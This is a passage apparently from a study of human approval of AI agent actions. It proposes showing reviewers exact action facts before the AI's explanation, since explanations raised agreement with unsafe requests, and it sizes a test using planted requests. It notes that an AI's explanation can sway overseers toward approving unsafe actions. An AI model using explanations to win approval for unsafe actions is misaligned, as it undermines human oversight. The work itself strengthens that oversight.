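None of the experiments above tested this order, but it follows from their results, because explanations tended to make people more willing to agree and exact facts about the action made them less willing to approve unsafe requests. A developer can test it by planting harmless requests that reviewers ought to refuse, then comparing wrong approvals under this order with wrong approvals when the explanation comes first. Detecting a drop from 32.5% to 24.2% would take about 460 planted requests for each order, by the earlier formula for two independent sets, and more if the same few people review them all. The developer should also count refusals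 of good requests, because reviewers can reduce wrong approvals simply by refusing more of everything.
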